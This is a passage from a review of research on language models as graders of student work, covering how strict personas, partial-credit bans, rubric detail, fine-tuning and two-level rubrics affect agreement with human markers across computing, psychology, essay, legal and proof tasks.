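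The opening alone added less than two points to each model's error under the neutral persona. The ban on partial credit alone made Mistral and Llama give virtually every student zero. For Qwen, the minimum-score sentence added 6.2 points of error and the ban added 3.6. Together they added 10.9, roughly the sum of the two.

The ban contradicts the rest of the prompt. The breakdown of marks gives, for example, 1.5 points for preparing the images and 0.5 for loading the data. A student who does both correctly and then makes a mistake that stops the program has earned 2 points under the breakdown, but she gets nothing under the ban if "the task" means the whole question. A human assistant would ask the instructor, or assume that the instructor hadn't meant to override the breakdown. The model also had to judge from the code alone whether each task ran correctly, and so whether the ban applied,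 because nobody ran the code during grading and the software stripped all program output from the students' notebooks.

The ban on partial credit may explain part of the gap, since an instructor who bans it should expect lower marks than graders who award it. But it can't explain why all 570 students were given zero, when many of them had written working code.

A stern adjective that did little on a coding exam could have more influence on essays. *Persona Matters* (2026) used activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait such as optimism, to change scorers' personas without changing the prompt. The models scored 4,500 simulated student answers. Steering towards "good" or "optimistic" generally made them lenient and steering towards "evil" made them harsh, by about the same amount for every type of student. The effect was much larger on English tasks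 than on science tasks, where tightly constrained rubrics limited it.

### Three patterns of failure

Mean absolute error doesn't show how a model arrived at its low marks. Under the strict persona, Gemma-3-27B had an error of 11.55 without giving anyone zero on the first question. GLM-4-32B had a smaller error, 9.66, but gave zero on that question to 273 of the 570 students. To classify the failures, Habibullah and colleagues counted how many students with zero on the first question got any marks on the second, for each of the 17 open-weight models and two closed ones.

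Five models, including Mistral and GLM-4.5-Air, mostly gave zero for whole scripts, so a student who got zero on the first question nearly always got zero on the second too. Nine models, including both closed ones, gave few zeros and marked students down more evenly, much as a severe human examiner would. The other five, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, gave many zeros on the first question, but more than half of those students still got marks on the second.

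Models that zeroed single questions in this way sometimes gave rationales that contradicted their scores. The researchers read the rationales of two such models for every student given zero on the first question. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 437 of these zeros, and 86 of its rationales (20%) listed positive marks. Qwen3-Coder-30B gave 357, and 152 of its rationales (43%) did the same. In one case, both human graders had given the student full marks, 12 out of 12. The model's rationale mentioned two shortcomings and itemised 10 points of credit, but the score was 0. A teacher who imports only the scores would miss this, but a simple check that the itemised marks add up to the total would catch it.

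The model seems to have followed the ban when it filled in the score and the rubric when it wrote the rationale. Habibullah and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting the breakdown of marks, which should reduce the error if the zeros come from a conflict between the breakdown and the ban. Instead, the error rose for all five models they tried, from 9.66 to 15.58 for GLM-4-32B. Deleting the breakdown under the neutral persona made little difference. Perhaps the breakdown had kept scores up by giving the model subtotals to add. But the rubric was still in the prompt, so the deletion only weakened the conflict, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Habibullah and colleagues say they have classified the failures but not explained them.

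They also tried to reduce the strict persona's effect without removing it, using four models and the first 100 students. In one repair, the model graded each line of the rubric in a separate call, which made it harder to give a whole question zero. This brought GLM-4-32B from 8.90 to 5.01, back under the limit, but it hardly helped the other three models, and Llama-3.1-8B gave zero on every line. In another repair, the model graded each question with both the strict and the neutral prompt, and a third call with the neutral persona settled any differences. Errors returned to roughly their neutral level because the third call mostly agreed with the neutral mark, but the instructor could simply delete the strict instruction and avoid the extra calls.

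### The same preamble on a second exam

The second exam came from an introductory AI course at the same university. The 1,038 students answered three questions on machine learning, for a maximum of about 65 points. The human graders differed by 5.13 points on average, and Habibullah and colleagues raised the limit for usable marking in proportion, to 15.7. The strict persona made ten of the 17 open-weight models worse and improved the other seven. Four of the ten went over the limit, one by giving every student zero.

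The models improved because they had been too generous. Under the neutral persona, 15 of the 17 over-marked this exam, whereas most had under-marked the first one. Qwen3-Coder-30B is a clear example of this improvement.

| Exam | Persona | Signed error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (35 points) | Neutral | −2.70 | 4.50 |
| Computer vision (35 points) | Strict | −14.91 | 14.91 |
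| Machine learning (65 points) | Neutral | +10.44 | 11.12 |
| Machine learning (65 points) | Strict | −1.55 | 5.58 |

The preamble lowered this model's average total by about 12 points on both exams. This more than tripled the error on the first exam, where the marks were already too low, but cancelled an excess of about 10 points on the second. Across the 16 models that continued marking, those that over-marked more under the neutral persona tended to benefit more from the strict one (a correlation of −0.73).

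Cancelling a model's average bias doesn't make it better at applying the rubric. Gemma-3-12B's signed error on the second exam fell from +9.13 to +0.09 because it had become too harsh on some students by about as much as it was too generous to others. Its mean absolute error was still 6.79, well above the human baseline.

Results from only one exam would have been misleading for several models. The strict persona seemed to have almost no effect on Qwen3-Coder-480B on the first exam, but on the second the model over-marked by 9.52 points under the neutral persona, and the strict one nearly halved its error. The lenient persona's effects were just as unpredictable. It cut the error of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 4.69 to 2.69 on the first exam, where the model had been harsh, and raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the second. It also pushed Flash-Lite to 17.86 on the second exam, the only time a closed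 model went over the limit.

It isn't clear why the same models graded harshly on one exam and generously on the other. The two exams had different questions, rubrics and graders, and the second had no guidelines document. Severity can also depend on parts of the prompt that don't mention it. Removing the reference solution from the first exam's prompt changed Flash-Lite's signed error from −1.78 to +3.30. It also cut Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's error from 7.49 to 3.12, apparently because Qwen had been penalising harmless departures from the solution, such as different variable names. Removing the solution didn't help Qwen on the second exam.

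The instruction to be "strict" is difficult to apply partly because it doesn't specify how much more harshly the model should grade. In their experiment on rubric detail, Corsi and colleagues gave a clearer target by including the usual distribution of grades in some of the prompts.

### Fine-tuning on marked work

Researchers can also teach a model how severely to grade by training it on marked scripts. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 marked answers from the two exams, using the average of the two human marks as the target for each answer. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then tested the models on held-out work from 114 students on the first exam and 208 on the second.

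The mean absolute error, averaged over the five models, fell from 5.54 to 1.87 on the first exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the second. The models' performance, which had differed widely at first, became almost equal. On the third-grader test, nine of the ten model-exam combinations did better than a human grader, and the tenth did about as well.

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the strict persona's effect. Before fine-tuning, the persona raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's error on the first exam's held-out scripts from 4.06 to 23.81. Afterwards, the errors under the two personas were 1.89 and 1.85. None of the three harsh personas raised any tuned model's error by more than 0.32 on either exam. The lenient persona still raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's error by up to 1.81.

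The models learned all this from the marks alone. Training them to also reproduce a breakdown of marks that Gemini had written for each answer gave no better results on the first exam and worse results on the second. The human marks evidently contained much information about severity and partial credit that the neutral prompt hadn't conveyed. Some of it carried over between exams, since training on the first exam alone reduced the average error on the second from 7.95 to 5.36. Both exams come from one university, so the models may have learned a local style of marking as well as a general skill.

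A tuned model whose grades don't change with the persona probably wouldn't respond to a reasonable request to mark more strictly either, so a department that changed its policy might have to retrain the model instead of editing the prompt.

Adding marked examples to the prompt helped less. Two examples per question reduced Qwen3-Coder-30B's error from 4.50 to 3.34 on the first exam and from 11.12 to 5.84 on the second, even though a Gemini model had assigned the marks.

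Fine-tuning removes the problem, but Habibullah and colleagues don't know why the ban on partial credit makes some models stop grading, or why this never happened with a Qwen model. They also don't know why Qwen2.5-Coder-32B mostly gave zeros to single questions on one exam and to whole scripts on the other. They tested only two sentences that withhold credit, so other wordings might do more or less harm.

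### A liberal policy on a mathematics exam

Sapkota and Murshed had six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mark discrete mathematics exam answers from about 28 students. Each model marked under both a strict baseline policy and a more liberal one.

The liberal policy reduced the average error per question for all six models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 2.48 to 1.88 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 2.49 to 2.11. Errors in the exam totals fell too, from 12.66 to 8.00 for Gemini and from 18.39 to 13.75 for Claude Sonnet.

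This agrees with the results from the two computing exams, where a more lenient instruction helped models that were marking too low, but the evidence is weaker. Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal policy after seeing that the baseline was sometimes too harsh in preliminary grading, so its success on this exam is not very surprising. They don't give signed errors, which would show whether the liberal policy removed the harshness or overshot. They also had only one reference mark for each answer, so there is no human baseline. Even under the liberal policy, the best models matched the human mark exactly on only 22% of answers.

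Lower error doesn't guarantee a better ranking of the students. Under the liberal policy, the correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals dropped from 0.58 to 0.34, even though the model's error fell by more than a third. The model may have given extra credit to weak answers as well as promising ones. With only 28 students, though, the drop could be due to chance, and the correlations for ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed.

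A general instruction to be more generous would make the grading of partly correct work more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that can be far too hard on partly correct proofs, because a single flaw may lose the student several checkpoints and then lead to a further deduction as a "major error". But *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports slightly generous marks for imperfect handwritten solutions and almost no error on perfect ones.

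### Repairing code before marking it

A prompt can also change partial credit by changing what the model does before it gives a mark. *Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading* (Memon and Mohamed, 2025) compared two procedures for grading short, beginner-level Java programs. In the direct method, GPT-4 applied a rubric covering syntax, logic, output and style. In the reverse method, it corrected the program, listed the fixes and classified them as minor or major, then subtracted marks from a perfect score. The idea is that an almost correct program needs little repair and should keep most of its marks.

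Another model wrote the programs to be poor, moderate or good, and human teaching assistants marked them for comparison. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| Method | Poor | Moderate | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistants | 2.27 | 5.68 | 7.83 |
| Direct | 3.20 | 6.12 | 7.54 |
| Reverse | 4.25 | 6.73 | 8.99 |

The reverse method gave higher grades than the assistants at every level, with the largest gap on poor programs. The direct method's averages were within a point of the assistants' at every level. Memon and Mohamed also tried a 100-point rubric and scaled the results back to 10. This raised the reverse method's average for poor programs to 5.74, about three and a half points above the assistants' average. Their averages don't support their claims that the 100-point version often came within half a point of the assistants and that the reverse method is relatively strong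 on moderate and good programs.

The generosity probably comes in part from starting at full marks. If a student leaves out the main loop of a program, the model can write one and list it as a single fix. The number of fixes then reflects how easily GPT-4 could finish the program more than how much the student understood. The comparison is imperfect because the direct prompt required a score in each of the four categories, while the reverse prompt required one overall score. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A newer model might judge the repairs better, but it would still need a rule for how many marks to deduct for missing work.

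### Removing the middle level

If graders disagree most about partial credit, a rubric writer could remove it and ask only whether each criterion is met. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects agreement. ResearchRubrics is a benchmark for AI systems that search the web and write long reports, with 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Experts and three model graders judged whether a report met each criterion fully, partially or not at all, which earned it all, half or none of the criterion's weight.

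The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called macro F1. For one verdict, such as "partially satisfied",

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{cases where both graders gave the verdict}}{\text{times the human gave it} + \text{times the model gave it}}.$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Agreement between the models and the experts was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two, a rise of roughly 20 points.

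Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good systems from bad ones. But they made the two-level version by recoding "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which can by itself raise agreement a lot.

| | Model: satisfied | Model: partial | Model: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: satisfied | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Human: partial | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Human: not satisfied | 2 | 6 | 22 |

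F1 is 0.80 for "satisfied", 0.30 for "partial" and 0.73 for "not satisfied", which averages to 0.61. When "partial" and "not satisfied" are merged, F1 is 0.80 for both remaining verdicts, so the average rises by 19 points even though neither grader has changed a judgement. It rises because the 12 cases where one grader chose "partial" and the other "not satisfied" now count as agreement, and because the low score for "partial" is no longer part of the average.

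Two-level marking, which gives no credit for partly meeting a criterion, loses information about the work. If two students each satisfy half of the equally weighted criteria, and one partially satisfies the rest while the other misses them completely, three-level marking gives them 75% and 50%, but two-level marking gives both 50%. In ResearchRubrics, switching from three levels to two lowered the scores of the three AI systems by 6 to 8 percentage points and kept them in the same order. Two-level marking may be good enough for comparing systems over 101 tasks, but it is much less satisfactory for a student, who gets one mark and may want to know whether a half-finished argument was worth anything. A rubric writer can keep some of the information by splitting a criterion into smaller yes-or-no parts, but only where the idea divides naturally.

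Marking work only as correct or incorrect can also hide a bias. In *RefGrader* (2025), a model marked competition proofs from 0 to 7 and tended to give too many points to weak and partly correct ones. The same model would have looked good if tested only on separating correct proofs from incorrect ones.

A yes-or-no format also leaves graders with a difficult decision, because they still have to mark a half-met criterion as met or unmet. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared model judges with human experts in this format. The models agreed 89% to 98% of the time when the experts found that an answer failed a criterion, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the experts found the criterion satisfied, probably because the models and experts interpreted partial fulfilment differently. With a middle level, some of those disagreements might have changed the score by half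 of a criterion's credit instead of all of it.

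## Experiments on how much of the rubric to give the model

One sentence about severity can change every mark in a class, but the rubric takes up far more of the prompt. Researchers have tested whether giving a model more of the rubric makes it mark more like the people who use it. They had the same models mark the same work with no rubric, a short summary or the full text. The full text didn't help at all on British university assignments, but it helped a good deal on some other tasks. Differences between the tasks may explain these results.

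### Twenty-seven prompts at three universities

Corsi and colleagues ran the most systematic of these tests, using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to grade their 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. The assignments include exam essays, coursework essays and research reports. Staff had already marked them on the usual British scale from 0 to 100, where 70 or above is a First, 60 to 69 is an upper second, and below 40 is a fail.

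The researchers varied three parts of the prompt and wrote three versions of each.

| Part of the prompt | Least | Middle | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric detail | No rubric | One line per degree class, plus the names of the criteria | The university's full published criteria |
| Calibration advice | None | The share of earlier work in each degree class | The same shares, plus a warning that models bunch marks in the middle |
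| Scoring strategy | Give a mark directly | Judge each criterion, then combine | Choose a degree class, then a mark within it |

Combining the three versions of each of the prompt's three parts gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 prompts. Each version had one fixed wording, so each prompt with the full rubric had a counterpart that differed only in having no rubric. The effect of the rubric is the average difference within these nine pairs.

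Even with "no rubric", the model had some guidance. Every prompt described it as an experienced examiner at the named university, marking undergraduate psychology out of 100. The prompts for criterion-by-criterion marking also listed the names of the criteria. The experiment therefore measures how much the detailed descriptions add to the model's existing rough standard for a British First.

The researchers compared all 27 prompts on a calibration set of 153 assignments, a fifth of the total, and chose one prompt for each model. They then tested only the chosen prompts on the 608 held-out assignments. Choosing the best prompt and reporting its score on the same assignments would have made the models look better than they are, because some prompts do well on a particular set of essays by luck.

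They chose by root mean squared error, which squares each gap between the two marks, averages the squares and takes the square root. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 20 marks adds twice as much to the average as two errors of 10.

### What the full rubric changed

Compared with no rubric, the full rubric changed the mean absolute error of Claude and GPT by at most 0.06 marks but raised Gemini's by 1.26. None of the three chosen prompts included the full rubric. Claude and Gemini did best with no rubric, and GPT did best with the one-line descriptions.

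Averaged over the three kinds of calibration advice, the full rubric raised Gemini's root mean squared error by about 2.4 marks when the model gave a mark directly, but by only 0.9 when it chose a degree class first. The one-line descriptions made almost no difference (an error of 9.5, against 9.4 with no rubric). The long text in particular seems to have made Gemini less accurate, though less so when the prompt also gave it a procedure for reaching a mark.

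The models differed in which parts of the prompt affected their accuracy. Rubric detail mattered most for Gemini, whose root mean squared error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 over the 27 prompts. Scoring strategy mattered most for Claude, which did best when it chose a degree class first. GPT's error stayed between 8.8 and 9.5 across the prompts, and no part had a reliable effect on its accuracy. Information about earlier grades cut the mean absolute error of Claude and Gemini by about half a mark. It made GPT no more accurate and lowered its marks, which were already too low, by 0.9 on average.

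No prompt was best at all three universities. The prompt that worked best for Gemini overall had no rubric, but it ranked 18th of 27 at Cambridge, where the best prompt included the full rubric. Corsi and colleagues correlated the prompts' rankings between each pair of universities. The correlations ranged from −0.61 to 0.53, with a median near zero, so a prompt that ranked high at one university was about as likely to rank low as high at another.

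The calibration set contained only 27 usable assignments from Cambridge and 32 from Nottingham, so much of the ranking of the prompts could be noise, although each university may need its own prompt. A department would have the same problem as the researchers, because thirty marked scripts are too few to identify the best of 27 similar prompts.

The finding about the full rubric also comes only from the 146 assignments in the calibration set that every model had marked with every prompt. The held-out results can't confirm it because no chosen prompt contained the full rubric.

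### Agreement on the held-out assignments

The best results on held-out work varied widely between universities. The table gives the best value that any model, or any combination of the three, achieved on each measure.

| University | Kappa | Rank correlation | Root mean squared error | Standard deviation of staff marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.616 | 0.68 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Nottingham | 0.420 | 0.48 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
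| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.345 | 0.43 | 10.5 | 11.2 |

All three kappas are below the usual 0.70 threshold. Published correlations between human markers range from 0.47 to 0.93. The rank correlation at Cambridge is well within that range, Nottingham's is at the bottom of it, and Manchester Metropolitan's is just below it.

The models do less well in the last two columns. A program that gave every assignment its university's average mark would have a root mean squared error equal to the standard deviation of the staff marks. The models' best results were lower than this by 1.7 marks at Cambridge, 0.7 at Manchester Metropolitan and only 0.3 at Nottingham. The models could put the work in a rough order, which a constant mark can't do, but at Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham their marks were hardly closer to the staff's than the average mark would have been.

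The mix of grades explains little of the difference in error between universities. The average error at Manchester Metropolitan was 3.1 marks larger than at Cambridge, and Corsi and colleagues attribute only 0.4 marks of that to Manchester having more very good and very weak work. Even among assignments that staff placed in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester and 2.4 at Cambridge. Differences in assignments, students' writing or local marking conventions could be responsible.

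### Marks pulled towards the middle

All three models gave weak work too many marks and strong work too few. The table gives the average signed error for the three models combined.

| Staff mark | Average signed error |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

When staff marks for two assignments differed by ten, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. The overall signed error, which was a few marks, does not show how much smaller the models' differences were.

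Some of this compression would appear even if the models graded perfectly. Each assignment has a single moderated mark, and a very high mark is more likely to have come from a generous marker than a harsh one. If two human markers would correlate at 0.7, a perfect marker would place essays that staff scored ten marks apart an average of seven marks apart. At 0.47, the bottom of the published range, the average gap would be 4.7 marks. The models' gaps are well below even that, so noise in the staff marks can't fully explain the compression.

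A marker who can't tell good work from bad also makes smaller errors by staying near the average. This probably explains why the compression was so hard to correct afterwards. Adding 3.9 to all of Claude's marks, to offset its harshness, cut its mean absolute error from 7.39 to 6.71. Corsi and colleagues then stretched the marks to match the spread of the staff's marks. Kappa rose from 0.459 to 0.491, but the mean absolute error went up to 7.58, higher than with no correction, because stretching enlarges the mistakes along with the real differences. Choosing prompts by squared error may itself have favoured marking close to the average.

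The longest calibration advice included a warning that language models bunch marks and an instruction to use the full range where the evidence justified it. This advice didn't make any model more accurate. Claude's error rose by 0.21, and both Claude's and GPT's marks dropped slightly.

Averaging several models, a common remedy for unreliable marking, only cancels errors in opposite directions. If staff gave an essay 75 and three models gave it 61, 63 and 65, the average would be 63, still 12 marks too low. All three models were too high or all three too low on 63.4% of the held-out assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. A weighted average of the models had a kappa within about 0.01 of the best single model's at every university.

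Each model gave almost the same marks when it re-marked 165 assignments five times, so random variation does not explain the problem either. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with staff least. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence of accuracy, and clearer rubric wording may not change that. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure for clarifying rubrics without human marks, which raised agreement among model graders but not their agreement with people.

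The models also relied on the surface features of the writing more than staff did. The researchers measured 33 features of each assignment, such as its length, range of vocabulary and spelling errors. These features and the university together accounted for 11% of the variation in staff marks, but 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks. Assignments with more complex sentences tended to get higher marks from every model, but sentence complexity had no detectable relation to staff marks.

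These results limit what a department can expect from rewording a prompt. The best of the 81 combinations of model and prompt had a root mean squared error of 8.6 marks on the calibration set, nearly the width of a degree class, which is about ten marks. Marked examples had helped a model on the computing exams, but these prompts contained none, because Corsi and colleagues wanted to test the models' own judgement rather than their ability to copy local marking.

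### Essays where the full rubric helped

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) made a similar comparison in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, using three large public collections of student essays and five open-weight models, three from Meta's Llama family and two from OpenAI. The full rubric helped on one of the three collections. The short prompt gave only the scale and, for analytic marking, the names of the traits, such as grammar or cohesion. The long prompt added the full description of each level. The table gives kappas for the best model, Llama-3.1-70B.

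| Collection | Marks per essay | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (American school essays) | One overall | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| DREsS (learners of English) | Three traits | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| ELLIPSE (learners of English) | Six traits | 0.321 | 0.235 |

When the models gave a single overall mark, the full rubric improved all five. For Llama-70B, it cut the average under-marking from 0.39 to 0.05 on a six-point scale. It also reduced the compression of the model's marks, raising their standard deviation from 0.72 to 0.91, close to the 1.01 of the human marks. So changing the prompt can sometimes reduce the bunching that Corsi and colleagues found.

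The scale probably explains much of the difference. The short prompt for ASAP 2.0 gave only the minimum score, 1, and the maximum, 6, so a model had to infer what separates a 3 from a 4. The British degree classes have public meanings that a model can learn from its training data, so a university's description of an upper second adds less information. This is an inference from two studies that also differ in their models and essays, and nobody has tested it directly.

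The full rubric usually made analytic marking worse. On DREsS, it lowered the kappa of all five models. On ELLIPSE, it slightly helped two of the weaker models but greatly hurt the strongest. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits impose too many constraints at once.

Both prompts left out that the writers were learning English, which may also have contributed, since people who mark learners' essays usually make allowances for language errors. Llama-70B under-marked grammar on ELLIPSE by about one point out of five with either prompt, and the full rubric increased its under-marking of cohesion from 0.12 to 0.55. Without that context, detailed descriptions of excellent English could well push a model further towards a native speaker's standard.

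A bias this large is at least easy to find. For most traits on ELLIPSE, five marked essays were enough to detect it.

### Separate questions, context and examples

Asking about each criterion separately should help if a long analytic rubric gives the model too much to judge at once. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often the model and the humans put pairs of answers in the same order. It is 1 if they always do and −1 if they never do. Severity doesn't affect it, and neither does compression that preserves the order.

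In one task, the models used a list of yes-or-no questions to judge whether a chatbot's reply followed its instructions. GPT-4o's tau was 0.167 when it answered the whole list in one call and 0.464 when it answered each question in a separate call. Llama's tau rose by almost as much. Both models leaned heavily towards "yes" in the single call.

On school essays, separate calls helped less, and the benefit depended on the model. Across 13 combinations of writing task and criterion, separate calls significantly improved Llama's agreement on 11. GPT-4o's agreement improved on six and fell on four.

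Huynh and colleagues then kept the calls separate and added background on how the human scoring worked to the essay prompts, along with three marked essays with high, medium and low scores. GPT-4o's agreement rose significantly on all 13. The average gain in tau was 0.09 on the first writing task, 0.02 on the second and 0.04 on the third. For Llama, two of the 13 improved and three got worse.

The essays in the first task were timed first drafts, and the human scorers had learned to overlook slips that a student could have fixed with more time. The added background included this convention, which may be why GPT-4o gained most on that task, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the background from that of the examples.

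The models also agreed more with human raters when the raters agreed with each other. GPT-4o's tau was 0.79 when all three raters gave a chatbot's reply the same overall score, and 0.22 when all three gave different scores. No rubric in the prompt could have fixed the lower result, since the raters themselves disagreed.

### Rubrics that software rewrites or splits

Instead of shortening a rubric, a developer can have software improve it. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, compares several ways of doing this with the simplest method, putting the experts' rubric in the prompt and asking for one score. The researchers tested five models on four kinds of work that experts had already scored.

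One alternative had a model rewrite the rubric with more structure and detail. Another split the rubric into parts that the model scored separately. For essays and for chatbot replies to harmful requests, the parts were weighted criteria that a model had derived from the rubric, and for the two biology tasks, they were checklist items. The last alternative used DSPy, an optimisation program that tries many prompts and keeps the one that does best on a set of practice answers, in this case written by another model. The table gives GPT-4.1's mean absolute error as a percentage of the scale.

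| Work | Original rubric | Rewritten | Split | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 46.9 |
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Records of an AI ordering DNA | 3.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 18.8 |

The original rubric was best or close to best on everything. Most differences were too small to mean much on essays and biology answers, but the elaborate methods were far worse on the harmful requests. Dev and colleagues think the optimised prompts fitted the artificial practice answers too closely, and that rewriting may simply add noise.

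Their headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points for the simple method, comes from comparing the newer models with weaker graders that used the same kind of prompt. It is therefore evidence for better models, not for simpler rubrics.

Splitting did help one weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The biology questions came with lists of up to 22 things to look for, and the model's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it checked each item separately. This fits the result for yes-or-no questions in Huynh and colleagues. Separate calls seem to help most when the rubric is already a list of distinct items and the model has trouble keeping track of them. Dividing a general judgement of quality into parts is different because the parts then need weights.

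Every method in the RAND comparison started from the experts' rubric, so the comparison doesn't show what happens without one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that models marking exams without a rubric gave higher scores and agreed less with one another. The official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. These results concern the level of the scores and the consistency of the models, not agreement with teachers. But Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on marking legal answers, concludes that a task-specific rubric does more than anything else to bring model and human marks together. Nagl adds that the studies compare models with different kinds of human mark and rarely report how well the humans agreed with one another.

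The rubric could add much less for the British assignments, because the university criteria had to cover dozens of different ones. They could describe a First in general terms but could not list the points that a good answer to a particular question should contain. A model can often guess the general description, but it is much less likely to guess that a biology question needs a particular control experiment or that a teacher will accept a rough draft. Rubric text seems to be worth including when it supplies such details, and the British study didn't test any text that did.

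### When the human rubric scores are the problem

If people using a rubric can't reliably tell better work from worse, a model that copies their marks perfectly will have the same weakness. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experienced lawyers could recover a known order of quality with a rubric, and whether they did better by comparing two answers.

The researchers took 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as redrafting an indemnity clause or summarising a court order. Legal experts had already written a detailed rubric for each. The researchers then told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer of each kind and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The 51 lawyers produced 1,539 rubric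 scores and 1,530 comparisons.

In the direct comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers with the rubric, that answer came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

When the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgements on each task and ranked the three levels, the rank correlation with the intended order averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. These figures overstate the gap for a single lawyer, because each comparison had about 17 judgements, and pooling that many turns a modest but steady preference into a nearly perfect ranking.

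The individual criteria often failed to separate answers from different levels. When the researchers compared these answers on one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. If a rubric gives a point for mentioning an issue, a thorough analysis and a passing reference both earn that point.

Length accounts for much of the advantage of comparisons. Better answers were usually longer, so the researchers reversed which answer was longer in 300 more pairs and had lawyers judge them. They estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. Without that part, the 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the rubric's figure. But discounting all of it would be unfair, because careful legal analysis often takes more words, and length may have influenced the rubric scores too.

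The rubrics may also have been a poor match for this test, since they were designed to check the content of legal work, not to detect whether a model had followed an instruction to show more nuance. Yang and colleagues accept that the result could be specific to these rubrics.

All eight model graders tested also recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them. GPT-5.4's ranking of the levels agreed more with the lawyers' ranking when both used comparisons (0.375) than when both used the rubric (0.200).

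A comparison gives a student no mark or reasons, and Nagl still prefers rubrics for exams because students can check and dispute each point. But on these tasks, a model that reproduced all the lawyers' rubric scores would have ranked the better answer higher only 54% of the time.

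## Case studies of student intent and partial understanding

Agreement measures such as kappa show how far apart two graders are, but finding out how each one interpreted the student's meaning requires reading the answers on which they disagree. Few studies have done this, and most of them are small. These studies report that some model graders infer too little from an answer and withhold credit for understanding that a teacher would recognise, while others infer too much and give credit for knowledge the student never showed.

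### Skipped steps and unfamiliar proofs

The proof study by Mahinpei and colleagues describes in detail a model that reads too little. Students in a computer science course on economics and computing answered a question whose five parts built on one another. For each part, graders chose one listed level for the quality of the solution and another for the quality of the writing. In a sample rubric from the course, a fully correct solution earns 8 points, one with all the main ideas but minor flaws earns 6.5, and one with significant partial progress earns 5. The model grader was o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Two copies marked each part independently, and a third picked the better result.

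On solution quality, the model agreed with the graduate assistants 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduate assistants 62.7% of the time, well below the 86.7% agreement between the two groups. On the last part, the two groups agreed on 93.3% of submissions, but the model agreed with each group on only 33.3%. The table shows the number of disagreements for each part, out of 30 submissions.

| Part | Graduate and undergraduate | Graduate and model | Undergraduate and model |
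|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| D | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| E | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 49 | 56 |

The graduates disagreed with the model more often than with the undergraduates, and nearly all of the difference comes from parts B and E. On those parts, the graduates disagreed with the model 28 times but with the undergraduates only twice, so the assistants shared a clear standard. On C and D, the graduates disagreed with the model 21 times and with the undergraduates 17 times, so these parts were hard for anyone to mark consistently. This suggests a slightly different pattern from the one Mahinpei and colleagues describe, in which agreement falls on the later parts.

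The researchers then read the submissions that had divided the graders. When two assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. The model was often harsher on real errors. It also marked students down for not writing out enough of their reasoning, including steps that the course lets them skip. Sometimes it compared a proof with the instructor's solution and gave a lower level because the student had taken a different approach. The researchers don't say how often each happened.

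The model's comments on the errors seem to have been useful. Another 13 assistants ranked comments on the same submissions without knowing who had written them. When both human graders had left a comment, the model's came first in 28 of 81 rankings and the graduates' in 25. But on largely correct proofs, the assistants found the model's comments too long, and one objected that the steps were already clear enough.

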